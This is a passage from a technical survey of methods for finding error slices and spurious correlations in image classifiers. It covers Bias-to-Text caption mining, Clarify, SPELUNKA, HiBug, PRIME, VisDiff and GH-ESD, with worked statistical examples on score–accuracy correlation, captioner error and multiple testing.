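The ordinary network misclassified 4.4% of blond men and the joint bottleneck model 30.2%, so most of the errors on blond men that CB-SLICE would group are ones the ordinary network does not make. Konforti and colleagues mention that one can build a bottleneck on top of an existing network. This would keep the network's embedding, but the new label predictor could still weigh the concepts differently from the original last layer.

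Attribution maps, influence embeddings and the concept circuits that researchers trace inside vision transformers all come from the network that people intend to use. For an ordinary network, they are therefore the more relevant evidence, even though they are approximate. They can narrow a few hundred errors down to one suspected attribute, such as a tag in the corner of a photograph. Someone can then remove the tag to see whether the prediction changes.

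## Mining the captions of misclassified images

Concept bottlenecks and Domino's phrase retrieval can only name attributes on their lists. Caption mining takes its candidate words from descriptions of the images themselves, so it can return "bamboo" without anyone having to think of that word first. The best-known version is Bias-to-Text, by Kim and colleagues. It needs labelled images, the classifier's predictions, and ready-made captioning and CLIP models.

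### From captions to scored keywords

For each class, Bias-to-Text separates the validation images that the classifier got right from those it got wrong. A captioning model, usually ClipCap, captions each misclassified image, and a keyword extractor picks out the words and short phrases that recur in the captions.

Some words recur for uninteresting reasons. The captions of misclassified waterbirds will often contain "bird", but so would the captions of correctly classified ones. The method therefore compares how well each keyword $a$ fits the two groups of images:

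$$s(a)=\frac{1}{|D_{\text{wrong}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{wrong}}}\cos(x,a)\;-\;\frac{1}{|D_{\text{correct}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{correct}}}\cos(x,a)$$

Here $\cos(x,a)$ is the cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the image and the keyword. Suppose the classifier got three waterbirds wrong and four right, with these similarities:

| Keyword | Misclassified images | Mean | Correct images | Mean | Score × 100 |
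|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| forest | 0.25, 0.23, 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.22, 0.22, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.21 | 2.0 |
| bird | 0.27, 0.26, 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.285, 0.275, 0.265, 0.255 | 0.27 | −1.0 |

"Bird" fits every image better than "forest" does, but it fits the correctly classified images better than the misclassified ones, so its score is negative. Some of the scores Kim and colleagues print exceed 2, the largest possible difference between two cosines, so they appear to have multiplied their scores by 100, as in the last column.

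This score ranks words in the same order as Domino's naming formula would if the slice consisted of all the errors in the class. If $e$ is the class's error rate, the average embedding of the class is $e\,\bar z_{\text{wrong}}+(1-e)\,\bar z_{\text{correct}}$. Subtracting it from $\bar z_{\text{wrong}}$ leaves $(1-e)(\bar z_{\text{wrong}}-\bar z_{\text{correct}})$, which is a constant times the difference that Bias-to-Text uses. The benefit of using captions is that they provide a better list of candidate words to rank.

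Averaging over all the errors also gives a low score to a word that describes only a small group of them. Suppose that images with bamboo have a similarity of 0.28 to "bamboo", all others have 0.18, and no correctly classified image contains bamboo. The keyword scores 5.0 if half of the errors contain bamboo but only 1.0 if a tenth of them do, even though the classifier fails on every bamboo image in both cases.

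### Bamboo, men, flowers and a cave

On Waterbirds, the keywords for misclassified waterbirds included "bamboo" and "forest", which match the dataset's two kinds of land background. For blond people in CelebA, the method returned "man". Both problems were already known, so they are good tests of whether the method can recover an answer, but the attributes involved also have short, common names that any captioner would use.

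On ImageNet, Kim and colleagues found the keyword "flower" for ants that the classifier mislabeled as bees. The keyword shows only that CLIP scores these images as more similar to the word "flower" than images of correctly classified ants. It is plausible that the classifier has learned to associate bees with flowers, but ants on flowers might also be smaller in the picture or partly hidden by petals, which could explain the errors too.

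Dollar Street is a collection of photographs of household objects from rich and poor homes around the world. Caption mining produced the keyword "cave" for its misclassified wardrobes. One of the captions behind the keyword mistakenly places a wardrobe in Tanzania in a cave. The keyword would mislead someone who read it without looking at the pictures, but it is still useful because those pictures show homes unlike the ones in the classifier's training data.

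The CLIP score is not a reliable check for a mistake like this, because ClipCap writes its captions from the image's CLIP embedding. If CLIP places a dark room with rough walls close to "cave", the caption may contain "cave", and the word will then score highly. The score would be a more independent check if the captioner did not depend on CLIP. Kim and colleagues repeated the search with five captioning models and report that it still worked, so the results on their benchmarks do not depend on one captioner. But general captioners tend to learn from similar images and text on the web and may well share the same weaknesses, and the captions for chest X-rays were nonsense.

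El Kayouhi, Asma and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting B2T*, reproduced the work with the public code and their own re-implementations. They confirmed that the method can extract keywords for biases from the captions of misclassified images and that it outperforms other discovery methods. They could only partly confirm that adding the keywords to CLIP's prompts improves its classifications. They rejected the claim that the method identifies labelling errors, because it did not find relevant ones.

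### The correlation of −0.95

Kim and colleagues support their score with a correlation of −0.95 between a keyword's score and its "subgroup accuracy". If subgroup accuracy were the classifier's accuracy on images that show the attribute, this would be impressive, because one could find error slices by sorting words by score, without labelling any attributes.

They correlate the score with an AUROC, the same measure as the AUC used for the chest drains, and compute it from the same CLIP similarities as the score. The AUROC is the probability that a random correctly classified image is more similar to the keyword than a random misclassified one. In the example above, there are 12 ways to pair a correct image with a misclassified one. For "forest", the correct image has the higher similarity in 2 of the 12 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.17. For "bird", it has the higher similarity in 9 of the 12,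 so the AUROC is 0.75. The keyword with the higher score has the lower AUROC, which is almost inevitable because both numbers summarise how far apart the same two groups of similarities are.

The link is exact if the similarities in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread $\sigma$. The difference between a random correct image and a random misclassified one then has mean $-s$ and standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt2$, so

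$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{-s}{\sigma\sqrt2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take a spread of 2 (on the scale multiplied by 100) and five keywords with scores of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Their AUROCs are 0.76, 0.64, 0.50, 0.36 and 0.24, and the correlation between scores and AUROCs is −0.9997. The calculation did not involve what any image contains, or what the classifier uses. Real keywords differ in spread and real similarities are not perfectly bell-shaped, which would be enough to bring the figure down to something like −0.95.

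A word can score higher than another even when the classifier is more accurate on the images that show it. Suppose a class has 1,000 images and the classifier gets 50 wrong. "Bamboo" appears in 5 images, all misclassified. "Branch" appears in 30 of the errors and in 190 of the 950 correct images. If showing the object raises an image's similarity to the word by 0.05, "branch" scores 2.0 and "bamboo" 0.5, although the classifier gets 86% of the branch images right and none of the bamboo images. The score depends on the difference between two shares (60% of errors and 20% of correct images for "branch"), while accuracy also depends on the total number of errors in the class.

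Kim and colleagues also list accuracies beside the scores, which seem to come from counting the images whose captions contain the keyword. In their Waterbirds results, those accuracies correlate with the scores at about −0.06 for waterbirds and −0.57 for landbirds. In *Clarify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2024) ran Bias-to-Text and printed both numbers for the top ten keywords of each of six ImageNet classes. Correlations calculated from those numbers range from −0.65 for "loupe" to +0.13 for "academic gown". These figures are noisy, since each rests on ten keywords that were all extracted from errors, but they are far from −0.95, so the score is better treated as a rough filter than as an estimate of accuracy.

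### Keywords against human descriptions on ImageNet

Lee and colleagues ran Bias-to-Text to compare it with descriptions that people write. Their tool, Clarify, displays the correct and misclassified images of a class side by side and asks the user to complete the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ____ in it." It computes the CLIP similarity between the user's phrase and every image, then looks for the threshold that best separates the errors from the rest. The user sees an error score:

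$$2\,(\text{Acc}-0.5)$$

Acc is the accuracy of that separation, with errors and correct images given equal weight. In the seven-image example, a threshold of 0.225 for "forest" selects two of the three errors and none of the four correct images, so Acc is 0.83 and the error score is 0.67. A phrase unrelated to the errors should score about 0, though choosing the best threshold raises the score when there are few images.

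On ImageNet, the team used Clarify themselves and described 31 failures, such as weasels in snow, partridges in tall grass and sliding doors on cars. Their description was never the top Bias-to-Text keyword for the same class, and it was among the top ten in only 5 of the 31 classes.

Many of the keywords restate the class. The top keyword for "bighorn", a wild sheep, was "goat", followed by "sheep", while the human description was "rocky hillside". The classifier got only one of the 17 "goat" images right, so the keyword does identify a group of errors, but it doesn't describe the surroundings. The captioner may have called the animals goats because they were hard to recognise, which would also explain the classifier's errors.

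Other keywords come from very few images. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, and "baby shower" came from three pictures of bakeries. The top keyword for "spotlight" was "street lamp", with a score of 3.32 and an accuracy of 0%, based on one image. Of the 60 keywords that Lee and colleagues print for six classes, 26 occur in three images or fewer. If a classifier gets 60% of a class right, a single image picked at random has a 40% chance of being an "error slice" with zero accuracy.

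To compare the keywords with the human descriptions, the team split each class into images more and less similar to a given description and measured accuracy on the part where the classifier did worse. That accuracy averaged 45.2% for the top keyword and 21.1% for the human description. The team also retrained the classifier to do well on both parts. Accuracy on the worse part rose from 21.1% to 28.7% with the human descriptions and fell slightly, from 45.2% to 44.3%, with the keywords.

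The comparison favours the human descriptions in some respects. It covers only classes in which the team had already found a failure, and the team chose its phrases while looking at error scores on the validation images. Accuracy on the validation images that fit those phrases is therefore bound to look low, although the classifier also did worse on the same kinds of image in ImageNet-V2, a separate collection. A description such as "many people in robes", used for the class "academic gown", would also seldom match an extracted keyword word for word. The keywords for that class included "graduates" and "graduation ceremony", which a person could easily turn into a similar description.

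A human description does not establish the cause of the errors either. The classifier misclassified every car with a sliding door, and Lee and colleagues attribute this to a spurious correlation, since sliding doors rarely appear on cars in the training set. But ImageNet also has a "minivan" class, and a photograph of a minivan with a sliding door arguably belongs in both classes.

Kim and colleagues intend their keywords to help a person find biases, not to automate the judgement. This answers a good part of the criticism. A person can quickly dismiss the keyword "goat" for a bighorn, whereas an automatic retraining procedure would use it. Lee and colleagues agree that keywords are useful in this role and relied on them in their ImageNet study. They captioned the images, extracted up to 50 keywords per class, and used the keywords' error scores to narrow 1,000 classes to the 100 most promising.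 Whoever described a class also saw its ten best keywords, so the descriptions are better evidence of what people find with keywords than of what they find without them.

People make some of the same mistakes as the keyword extractor. In a separate study, 26 participants, who were not required to know machine learning, used Clarify on Waterbirds and CelebA and took an average of 2.7 minutes per dataset. Many wrote "forest", "trees" or "men", but others wrote "birds" or "hair". Retraining with each participant's most successful phrase gave an average worst-group accuracy of 69.8% on Waterbirds, compared with 63.4% for ordinary training. On CelebA, the average was 83.6%, compared with 65.8% for the best method that used only class labels. However, identifying each participant's most successful phrase requires attribute labels.

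### Correlations across a whole dataset

Another drawback of looking only at errors is that the keywords for misclassified waterbirds describe the exceptions, such as forests, while the attribute that goes with the class is water. In *BiasEdit*, Seo, Park and colleagues (2026) object that finding the opposite of a bias is not the same as finding the bias. Inferring the bias from its opposite is easy when there are only two kinds of background, but much harder for a wardrobe in a "cave". The method also can't be used on a classifier that makes no errors, because there are no captions to mine.

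Zhang, Fryer and colleagues (2024), in *Common Sense Bias Modeling for Classification Tasks*, therefore mine the captions of every image in the dataset and do not use a classifier at this stage. They split each caption into noun phrases, such as "the girl" and "a big smile", and group phrases with similar text embeddings, so that "a beaming smile" and "a wide smile" count as one feature. The result is a table with a 1 wherever an image's caption contains a feature and a 0 elsewhere. For each pair of features they compute the phi coefficient,

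$$\phi=\frac{n_{11}n_{00}-n_{10}n_{01}}{\sqrt{n_{1*}\,n_{0*}\,n_{*1}\,n_{*0}}}$$

where $n_{11}$ counts the images with both features, $n_{10}$ those with only the first, and so on, and an asterisk stands for either value. A $\phi$ of 0 means that the features occur together as often as chance predicts. The correlation of 0.87 given earlier for the Waterbirds training set is a $\phi$.

Captions would yield that figure only if every caption of a bird on water mentioned the background. If they mentioned it only 60% of the time, regardless of the bird, $\phi$ would fall to 0.63. Such omissions weaken a correlation but do not eliminate it. Zhang and colleagues checked this on MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with human captions and labels for 80 kinds of object. For 20 features, the correlation between appearing in the caption and appearing in the labels was 0.545. The strengths of the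 associations between features, computed from captions and from labels, agreed more closely, at 0.781. Errors about individual images partly cancel out over the dataset, although the confidence intervals are wide (0.153 to 0.937 and 0.417 to 1.0, respectively).

How finely the phrases are grouped also matters. Very broad groups merged "man" and "woman" into "people", which hid the correlation between men and glasses in CelebA.

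Most of the correlations are harmless. Captions that mention "teeth" tend to mention "smile", and those that mention "waves" tend to mention "ocean". A person has to choose from the list the pairs that might mislead a classifier. Zhang and colleagues then trained classifiers to recognise one object in a pair and measured their accuracy on each combination of the two. They also tried reweighting the training images so that the two objects were no longer correlated. The table gives five of their pairs.

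| Object to recognise | Other feature | φ in captions | Average accuracy | Worst group | Worst group after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Couch | 0.06 | 93.5% | 84.9% | 90.6% |
| Cat | Keyboard | 0.07 | 97.2% | 94.8% | 95.3% |
| Dog | Frisbee | 0.09 | 92.7% | 88.3% | 90.3% |
| Umbrella | Person | 0.10 | 88.0% | 76.1% | 81.4% |
| Kite | Person | 0.10 | 96.3% | 93.7% | 94.5% |

The umbrella and kite pairs have almost the same $\phi$, yet the worst group is 11.9 points below average for umbrellas and 2.6 points for kites. The cat and couch pair has the weakest correlation of the five but the second-largest gap. $\phi$ is therefore a poor basis for deciding which pairs to treat first. The improvement after reweighting suggests that the correlations contributed to the errors, though extra weight can also help a combination that is merely rare.

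Seo and colleagues also search the whole training set, using keywords from a vision-language model. They keep only attributes that make a class more likely than it is overall. But if the only snowy photograph showed a waterbird, "snow" would pass this test and predict waterbirds perfectly. They therefore rank the remaining attributes by mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about the class from knowing whether the attribute is present. In the Waterbirds training set, the background provides 0.54 of the 0.78 bits needed to determine the class, while "snow" would provide about 0.0004 bits. The ranking therefore deals with keywords that appear in only one or two images, but words such as "duck" and "seagull" might also provide a lot of information. The method removes only the class name, so a person still has to recognise that these words describe the bird and are not spurious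 attributes.

### Retrieved images and captioner error

In image search, there is often no correct answer and so no errors to caption. *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) looks for associations in models such as CLIP when people use them to retrieve images. The program captions every image in a collection, uses a language model to extract the entities (objects, descriptions and settings) and merges those with the same meaning. It then ranks the images by their similarity to a query and compares how often each entity occurs in the top $k$ and in the whole collection. For example, when AIMv2 searched a set of faces for a "good" person, smiling faces were over-represented in the results.

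A captioner that often overlooks smiles might seem to ruin such a comparison. Parent and colleagues prove that it need not. Let $p$ be the true share of all images that contain an entity, and $p_k$ the share among the retrieved images. The captioner mentions the entity with probability $\alpha$ when it is there and with probability $\beta$ when it is not. The expected share of captions that contain it is

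$$\alpha p+\beta(1-p)=\beta+(\alpha-\beta)\,p$$

in the whole collection, and the same with $p_k$ in place of $p$ among the retrieved images. When one subtracts the first from the second, the lone $\beta$ cancels:

$$\Delta_{\text{obs}}=(\alpha-\beta)(p_k-p)=(\alpha-\beta)\,\Delta_{\text{true}}$$

The observed gap has the right sign as long as the captioner mentions the entity more often when it is present than when it is absent. Suppose 40% of the retrieved images and 20% of all images contain smiles, and the captioner mentions a smile with probability $\alpha = 0.6$ when one is present and $\beta = 0.05$ when none is. Then 27% of the retrieved images' captions and 16% of all captions will mention smiles, so the true gap of 20 points shrinks to 11 but stays positive.

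These are expected values, and small samples vary. The accompanying theorem guarantees the right sign with probability $1-\delta$ if the shrunken gap is larger than

$$\epsilon=\sqrt{\tfrac12\left(\tfrac1k+\tfrac1n\right)\ln\tfrac4\delta}$$

for a collection of $n$ images. With 2,000 images, the top 100 and 95% confidence, $\epsilon$ is 0.15. The program usually reports gaps from 0.05 upwards, so the guarantee would not cover many of them. The bound is a cautious one, however, and the program also resamples the images 1,000 times and keeps only gaps whose confidence interval excludes zero.

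The derivation uses one $\alpha$ and one $\beta$ for both sets of images, and this assumption is harder to defend. Imagine a search for "a day at the seaside" in a collection where 20% of all images contain a kite, as do 20% of the retrieved ones. The captioner never invents a kite. Over a beach, where one expects kites, it mentions 90% of them, and in the collection as a whole it mentions 60%. Then

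$$\Delta_{\text{obs}}=0.9\times0.2-0.6\times0.2=0.18-0.12=0.06$$

The true gap is zero, but the observed gap is large enough to report. Resampling would not reveal the mistake because every resample uses the same captions, and with 300 retrieved images the confidence interval would exclude zero. The observed gap can also have the wrong sign. If kites were in 25% of all images and 20% of the retrieved ones, the captions would mention them for 15% of all images and 18% of the retrieved ones, and kites would appear over-represented when they were under-represented.

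Some evidence suggests that captioners behave like this. *SpurLens* (2025) tested models that take both images and text, and found that they recognise objects less often and describe them less accurately when the usual surroundings are missing. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (Nair, Tokas and Kerner, 2025) describes how captioning models can amplify the biases of their training data. A retrieval model ranks typical scenes highly, and captioners probably perform best on those scenes, so differences in detection rate like the one in the kite example may be fairly common.

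Parent and colleagues tested their program on cases where they knew the answer. In photographs of jewellery and of happy faces, the frequencies from the captions closely followed those from the labels, and three different captioners gave similar results. However, a ring is usually the main object in a picture of a ring, so its detection rate has less room to vary than that of a kite in the distance. In another test, they turned a random half of a set of television photographs grey and searched for "expensive". None of the top 20 results were grey, compared with about 10 expected by chance. Removing the black-and-white direction from the query's embedding raised the proportion of grey results to about half. This is good evidence that the model used greyness in its ranking, and it does not depend on the captions, because the team knew which images they had changed.

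Their other results are harder to interpret. On Waterbirds, the program extracted "water", "ocean", "trees" and "forest" as frequent entities, which shows that the captions mention backgrounds but not that a model associates them with a kind of bird. Of 15 associations found in one collection of faces, 14 had the same sign in a second. This is unlikely to be chance, but a captioner that made the same mistakes in both collections could also produce it. The program's entities also predicted which images would be in the top 5% for a query, with an average AUROC of 0.93. Part of that accuracy, as with Bias-to-Text, comes from using the same CLIP space twice, to rank the images and to measure their similarity to the entities' names. The comparison with other methods is more informative because they used features from the same space. For jewellery, with 16 features each, the program's AUROC was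 0.93 and the best alternative's was 0.80.

Different detection rates could also distort Bias-to-Text, since it too compares two sets of images that may differ in difficulty. The classifier is more likely to misclassify a blurred, dark or unusual photograph, and the captioner is more likely to describe it wrongly, so wrong captions will be concentrated among the misclassified images. "Goat" and "cave" may both have become keywords this way.

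Labelling a sample of images from each set by hand can show whether a difference in caption rates is real or comes from the captioner's errors. For example, captions might mention kites in 18% of the retrieved images and 12% of the whole collection. If the hand labels show that captions mention 90% of the kites in the retrieved images but only 60% of those in the whole collection, the corrected rates are 0.18/0.9 and 0.12/0.6. Both equal 0.2, so the difference disappears. Checking every entity this way would take too long, but it is feasible for the few that someone intends to act on.

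## Attributes proposed by language models and then checked

Most of the methods described so far start from the images and look for words to describe them afterwards. Another approach is to start with a list of attributes that might matter, have a model tag every image for each one, and compute the classifier's accuracy for each attribute and combination of attributes. Each resulting slice has a name from the start, and its images share the named attributes as long as the tags are correct. Slice Finder searched census data in much the same way, but the attributes were already columns in the data.

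Clustering works only if images with shared attributes have similar embeddings. *PRIME* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2023) tested this on CelebA. In 34% of comparisons, two photographs that shared at least five labelled attributes were farther apart in CLIP space than two random photographs. The figure would be 50% if shared attributes had no relation to distance.

*HiBug* (Chen, Li and Xu, 2023) uses ChatGPT to propose attributes, and *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) extends the search to combinations of attributes with background and image quality. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents VisDiff, which proposes differences between two sets of images. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces tags with full sentences.

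| Method | Proposes | Tags | What counts as a finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiBug | ChatGPT | BLIP | Accuracy below the model's average |
| HiBug2 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | At least 10 images, more than 20 points below average |
| PRIME | RAM, an image tagger | RAM | A large drop to which every tag contributes |
| VisDiff | GPT-4, from captions | CLIP | A better fit to one set than the other, with p < 0.05 |
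| GH-ESD | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen2.5-VL | More errors as the match gets stronger |

### HiBug and HiBug2

To examine a classifier that detects lipstick, HiBug asked ChatGPT for attributes that describe human appearance, and got suggestions such as hair colour, age and glasses. It then used BLIP, a model that can answer questions about images, to find the possible values of each attribute from a representative sample and to assign values to every photograph. It grouped the photographs by these values and reported the groups on which the classifier had low accuracy.

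It also labels a failure as a spurious correlation if the classifier's predictions correlate strongly enough with the attribute. This is weak evidence that the classifier relies on the attribute. Women wear lipstick more often than men, so the predictions of a lipstick classifier that used only the lips would also correlate with gender.

HiBug's attributes mostly describe the main object. HiBug2 therefore requests attributes separately for the object, the background and the whole image. It also has GPT-4 compare pairs of images from the dataset, and asks which attributes could make similar classes hard to distinguish. One attribute for a set of bear photographs was whether a man-made object was visible. Although this seemed irrelevant, BLIP, here the classifier being tested, tended to mistake black bears for sloth bears when the picture included an object such as a zoo fence.

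HiBug2 returned 1,086 error slices defined by three attributes for a ResNet-18 and five classes of bear (including teddy bears), with 850 images per class. Several slices can reflect the same fault. When Chen and colleagues retrained the network on 20 images of white, sitting teddy bears, accuracy rose from 50% to 87.5% on that slice and from 84.0% to 86.2% on slices that shared one of the two attributes. Accuracy on the remaining data fell from 82.9% to 79.1%.

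GPT-4 can also predict hard images without information about the classifier. When the team asked it for combinations likely to cause confusion between similar classes, the network's accuracy on them was 18.4% lower than its overall accuracy. A language model can predict that occluded, blurred or oddly posed objects are hard to recognise, so many of its proposals will have an error gap without involving any spurious attribute.

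### PRIME

PRIME gets its attributes from RAM, which tags each image with words such as "grass" or "zoo", rather than from a language model. For each class, it keeps the tags that occur often enough and tries every combination of up to four. In the main experiment on Living17, a set of 17 animal classes, a combination had to cover at least 30 images to qualify, and accuracy on those images had to be at least 30 points below the accuracy for the class. Removing any one tag also had to raise accuracy, by at least 10 points for a pair, 5 for three tags and 2.5 for four.

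This last condition keeps irrelevant words out of the description. On new images of apes, for example, the network's accuracy was 69% to 73% for each of the tags "hang", "branch" and "black", 55% to 56% for each pair, and 41% for all three together.

On Waterbirds, PRIME returned 21 combinations of tags. The classifier's accuracy was 62.5% on landbirds tagged "black" and "sea", compared with 87.4% on all landbirds, and 10.5% on waterbirds tagged "wood", compared with 33% on all waterbirds. Other combinations included "boat", "water" or "tree". Most of the combinations probably reflect the correlation between bird type and background that Sagawa and colleagues built into the dataset.

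### VisDiff

VisDiff compares any two sets of images, such as a classifier's errors and its correct predictions. It captions 20 random images from each set, and GPT-4 proposes differences based on the captions. VisDiff repeats this several times with new samples. CLIP then measures how well each proposal fits every image, and VisDiff ranks the proposals by AUROC. It discards those for which a t-test finds no significant difference between the two sets. RadDiff (2026) adapts this design to radiology images.

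Unlike keyword extraction, a language model can combine several captions into a phrase such as "people posing for a picture". On the hardest part of VisDiff's benchmark, where the two sets of images differed in something like yoga versus meditation, VisDiff's first answer scored 61% and the best of its top five scored 80%. Neither set in that test contained images from the other. When the researchers mixed the sets so that each contained 30% of the other's images, the score for the first answer fell from 63% to 49%.

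Small slices are a more serious problem. An attribute that appears in 5% of the errors is often missing from a sample of 20, and when it is present, GPT-4 may have to identify it from a single caption.

Dunlap and colleagues applied VisDiff to images that both a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-101 misclassified. One of the two top descriptions was "people interacting with objects". To check it, they used a separate object detector to find the images with people, then compared accuracy in classes where about half the images had people. The ResNet-50 scored 67.2% with people and 70.0% without. The difference is in the predicted direction but under three points, so a top-ranked description does not necessarily mean a large gap in accuracy.

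### GH-ESD and relations between objects

GH-ESD, first released as SliceLens, tests phrases such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". The separate tags "bicycle", "person" and "occluded" would not specify which object hides the other. Zhang and colleagues designed GH-ESD for object detectors, which draw a box around each object, and for segmentation models, which mark an object's pixels. It examines each object or mistaken detection separately because a detector may find ten cars in a street photograph and miss an eleventh.

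The hypotheses come from two directions. Gemini 2.5 Pro lists reasons why a model might fail at the task, such as a bicycle lying on the ground. Separately, a vision-language model captions regions of sample images from the dataset, and a language model turns the recurring attributes into further hypotheses. Qwen2.5-VL then receives the coordinates of each region and has to answer yes or no to whether it matches the hypothesis. The matching score comes from the raw scores $z$ that the model gives to the two answers:

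$$c=\frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}+e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

If a hypothesis describes a real weakness, errors should become more common as the score $c$ increases. GH-ESD keeps the regions with $c$ above 0.5, sorts them by $c$, and fits a straight line to the errors within a sliding window. It accepts the hypothesis if the steepest slope in any window exceeds 0.2, meaning the error rate rises by more than two percentage points for each 0.1 increase in $c$.

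This rule can accept a hypothesis on weak evidence and reject a correct one. In a window of five regions, the smallest that the team's example allows, with scores of 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95, a single error on the last region gives a slope of 2, ten times the threshold, and the method uses the steepest of many windows. If a detector missed every object that matched a hypothesis, the error rate would be 100% throughout and the slope would be zero, so GH-ESD would reject an obvious failure unless some of the weaker matches were wrong.

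The team also tried a rank correlation with a significance test in place of the slope. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.78, compared with 0.77 for the slope, and it remained stable after a correction for multiple tests. Replacing a simple error-rate threshold with the slope had improved F1 by only 3.7% on average. Given these small differences, the acceptance rule seems to matter less in practice than the example suggests.

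### The GESD benchmark

To test the method, Zhang and colleagues collected the errors that four detectors and a segmentation model made on about 12,000 photographs. Three experienced researchers studied the errors and defined 21 slices for detection and 21 for segmentation, such as closed umbrellas that go undetected and dumpsters mistaken for trucks. Annotators spent 1,500 hours matching objects to these slices.

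The failures are real rather than planted, which is an advantage over Waterbirds. But the team replaced every prediction outside the defined slices with the correct answer, so all remaining errors belong to a known slice. A real audit would also have to deal with errors that fit no pattern.

| Images ranked | FACTS | HiBug | HiBug2 | GH-ESD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision in top 5 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
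| Precision in top 10 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Precision in top 20 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.66 |

These are the detection results, with HiBug2 using the same Gemini model as GH-ESD. FACTS was designed for whole images, so the team had to adapt it. GH-ESD also produced far fewer slices than HiBug2 (102 versus 3,666), and more of them matched an expert's slice in meaning (74% versus 36%). However, Gemini judged the matches and had also written many of GH-ESD's hypotheses.

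On segmentation, GH-ESD's precision-at-10 was 0.805. A slice can score highly and still have the wrong name. For aeroplanes whose outlines the model drew too large because they were partly hidden, the best slice had a precision of 0.9 but was named "airplanes with custom paint jobs". The only segmentation slice GH-ESD missed entirely was surfboards on land, which is also the slice most like a waterbird on land.

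GH-ESD scored 1.0 on both Waterbirds and CelebA, and between 0.64 and 0.69 on NICO++, slightly above FACTS. But the prompt for Waterbirds included the fact that the dataset's creators had cut out birds and moved them onto different backgrounds, and the prompt for NICO++ listed all six contexts. Someone auditing an unfamiliar dataset could not give the language model these hints.

Zhang and colleagues also retrained a detector with extra weight on images of bicycles partly hidden by people. Its average precision on bicycles rose to 33.6%, compared with 28.6% after ordinary retraining. The weighted run used a learning rate five times as high, which might account for part of the gain.

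### Two hundred attributes and no real effect

Suppose a language model proposes 200 attributes, and for each one we test, at the 5% level, whether the error rate is higher on images that have it. If none has any effect, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so about ten attributes will look significant. If the tests are independent, the chance of no false alarms is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.004%.

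The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Each attribute then needs a p-value below 0.00025, and the chance of even one false alarm is at most 5%. However, the stricter threshold misses effects that are real but moderate. In the earlier example of 1,000 waterbirds, the model misclassified 3.9% of the class. Among 50 images with a given attribute, five errors would be significant at the 5% level, but the corrected level requires nine. The 20 errors on land would be significant at both levels.

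The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the attributes one reports. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)}\le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

then reports the first $k$ attributes. With $m=200$ and $q=0.05$, the limits are 0.00025, 0.0005, 0.00075, 0.001, 0.00125 and so on. If the smallest p-values were 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0007, 0.0009 and 0.02, and all the others were larger, the procedure would report four attributes and Bonferroni only one. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence, which is a reasonable approximation for tags such as "sea", "water" and "boat".

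Neither correction helps if a model proposed the attributes after seeing the images later used to test them, which VisDiff and part of GH-ESD allow. A language model that reads 20 captions of errors may notice a pattern that occurs in those 20 images only by chance. The safest check is to test the attributes on a fresh sample, where on average only one in 20 false alarms will be significant again at the 5% level.

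A fresh sample also gives a fairer estimate of the gap, because some slices chosen for their low accuracy scored low by chance. Chen and colleagues retested HiBug's slices on new images. Slices that had been at least 20 points below average were only about 10 points below it for lipstick and for ten ImageNet classes, but still 24 points below it for retail products. PRIME's stricter conditions gave more stable results. It found 132 failure modes on Living17, each with a drop of at least 30 points, and 86% of them still had a drop of at least 25 points on unseen images.

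Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, build statistical testing into the search, though for language models rather than image classifiers. A language model proposes concepts that might bias the model under test, and their program generates versions of each input with more or less of the concept. The program starts with small samples, enlarges them for the concepts still under consideration, and corrects for the number of tests. Because the method changes the input, a positive result is also better evidence that the model relies on the concept than an error gap is.

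### Combinations and small slices

With $n$ attributes that each have $m$ possible tags, there are $\binom{n}{k}m^k$ combinations of $k$ attributes. For 20 attributes with four equally common and unrelated tags each, and a class of 850 images, this gives:

| Attributes combined | Possible slices | Images per slice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 213 |
| 2 | 3,040 | 53 |
| 3 | 72,960 | 13 |
| 4 | 1,240,320 | 3 |

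HiBug2 discards any slice with fewer than ten images, along with all slices formed by adding conditions to it, since those cannot contain more images. This made the search over four attributes about 510 times faster than trying every combination, but it does not make small slices more reliable.

A classifier that is right 78% of the time, as the ResNet-18 was before the team repaired it, will get at least five images wrong in 4.8% of random groups of ten. Five errors are enough for a group of that size to meet HiBug2's definition of an error slice. Only 0.04% of random groups of 50 would meet the definition. If 10,000 combinations covered exactly ten images each and none had any effect, about 480 would still count as error slices. Some of the 1,086 bear slices may well be accidents of this kind, but we can't tell how many from the count. A Bonferroni correction for 72,960 combinations, however,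 would be so strict that a slice of ten images would pass only if the classifier got all ten wrong.

### A watermark that nobody proposes

These methods cannot find an attribute that is not on the list. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of HiBug and let users add attributes by hand. But people can also overlook an attribute, such as the source tag on the horse photographs. A current language model might propose "watermark" because the horse example is now well known, but would be much less likely to propose the strip of padding around the aeroplanes.

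In GH-ESD's detection results, hypotheses from the dataset alone had a precision-at-10 of 0.21, compared with 0.62 for hypotheses from general knowledge and 0.73 for both together. This is lower than might be expected, since proposing attributes from the data should help find surprising ones. If a captioner ignores small print in the corner of a photograph, a watermark there will be missing from the captions the language model receives.

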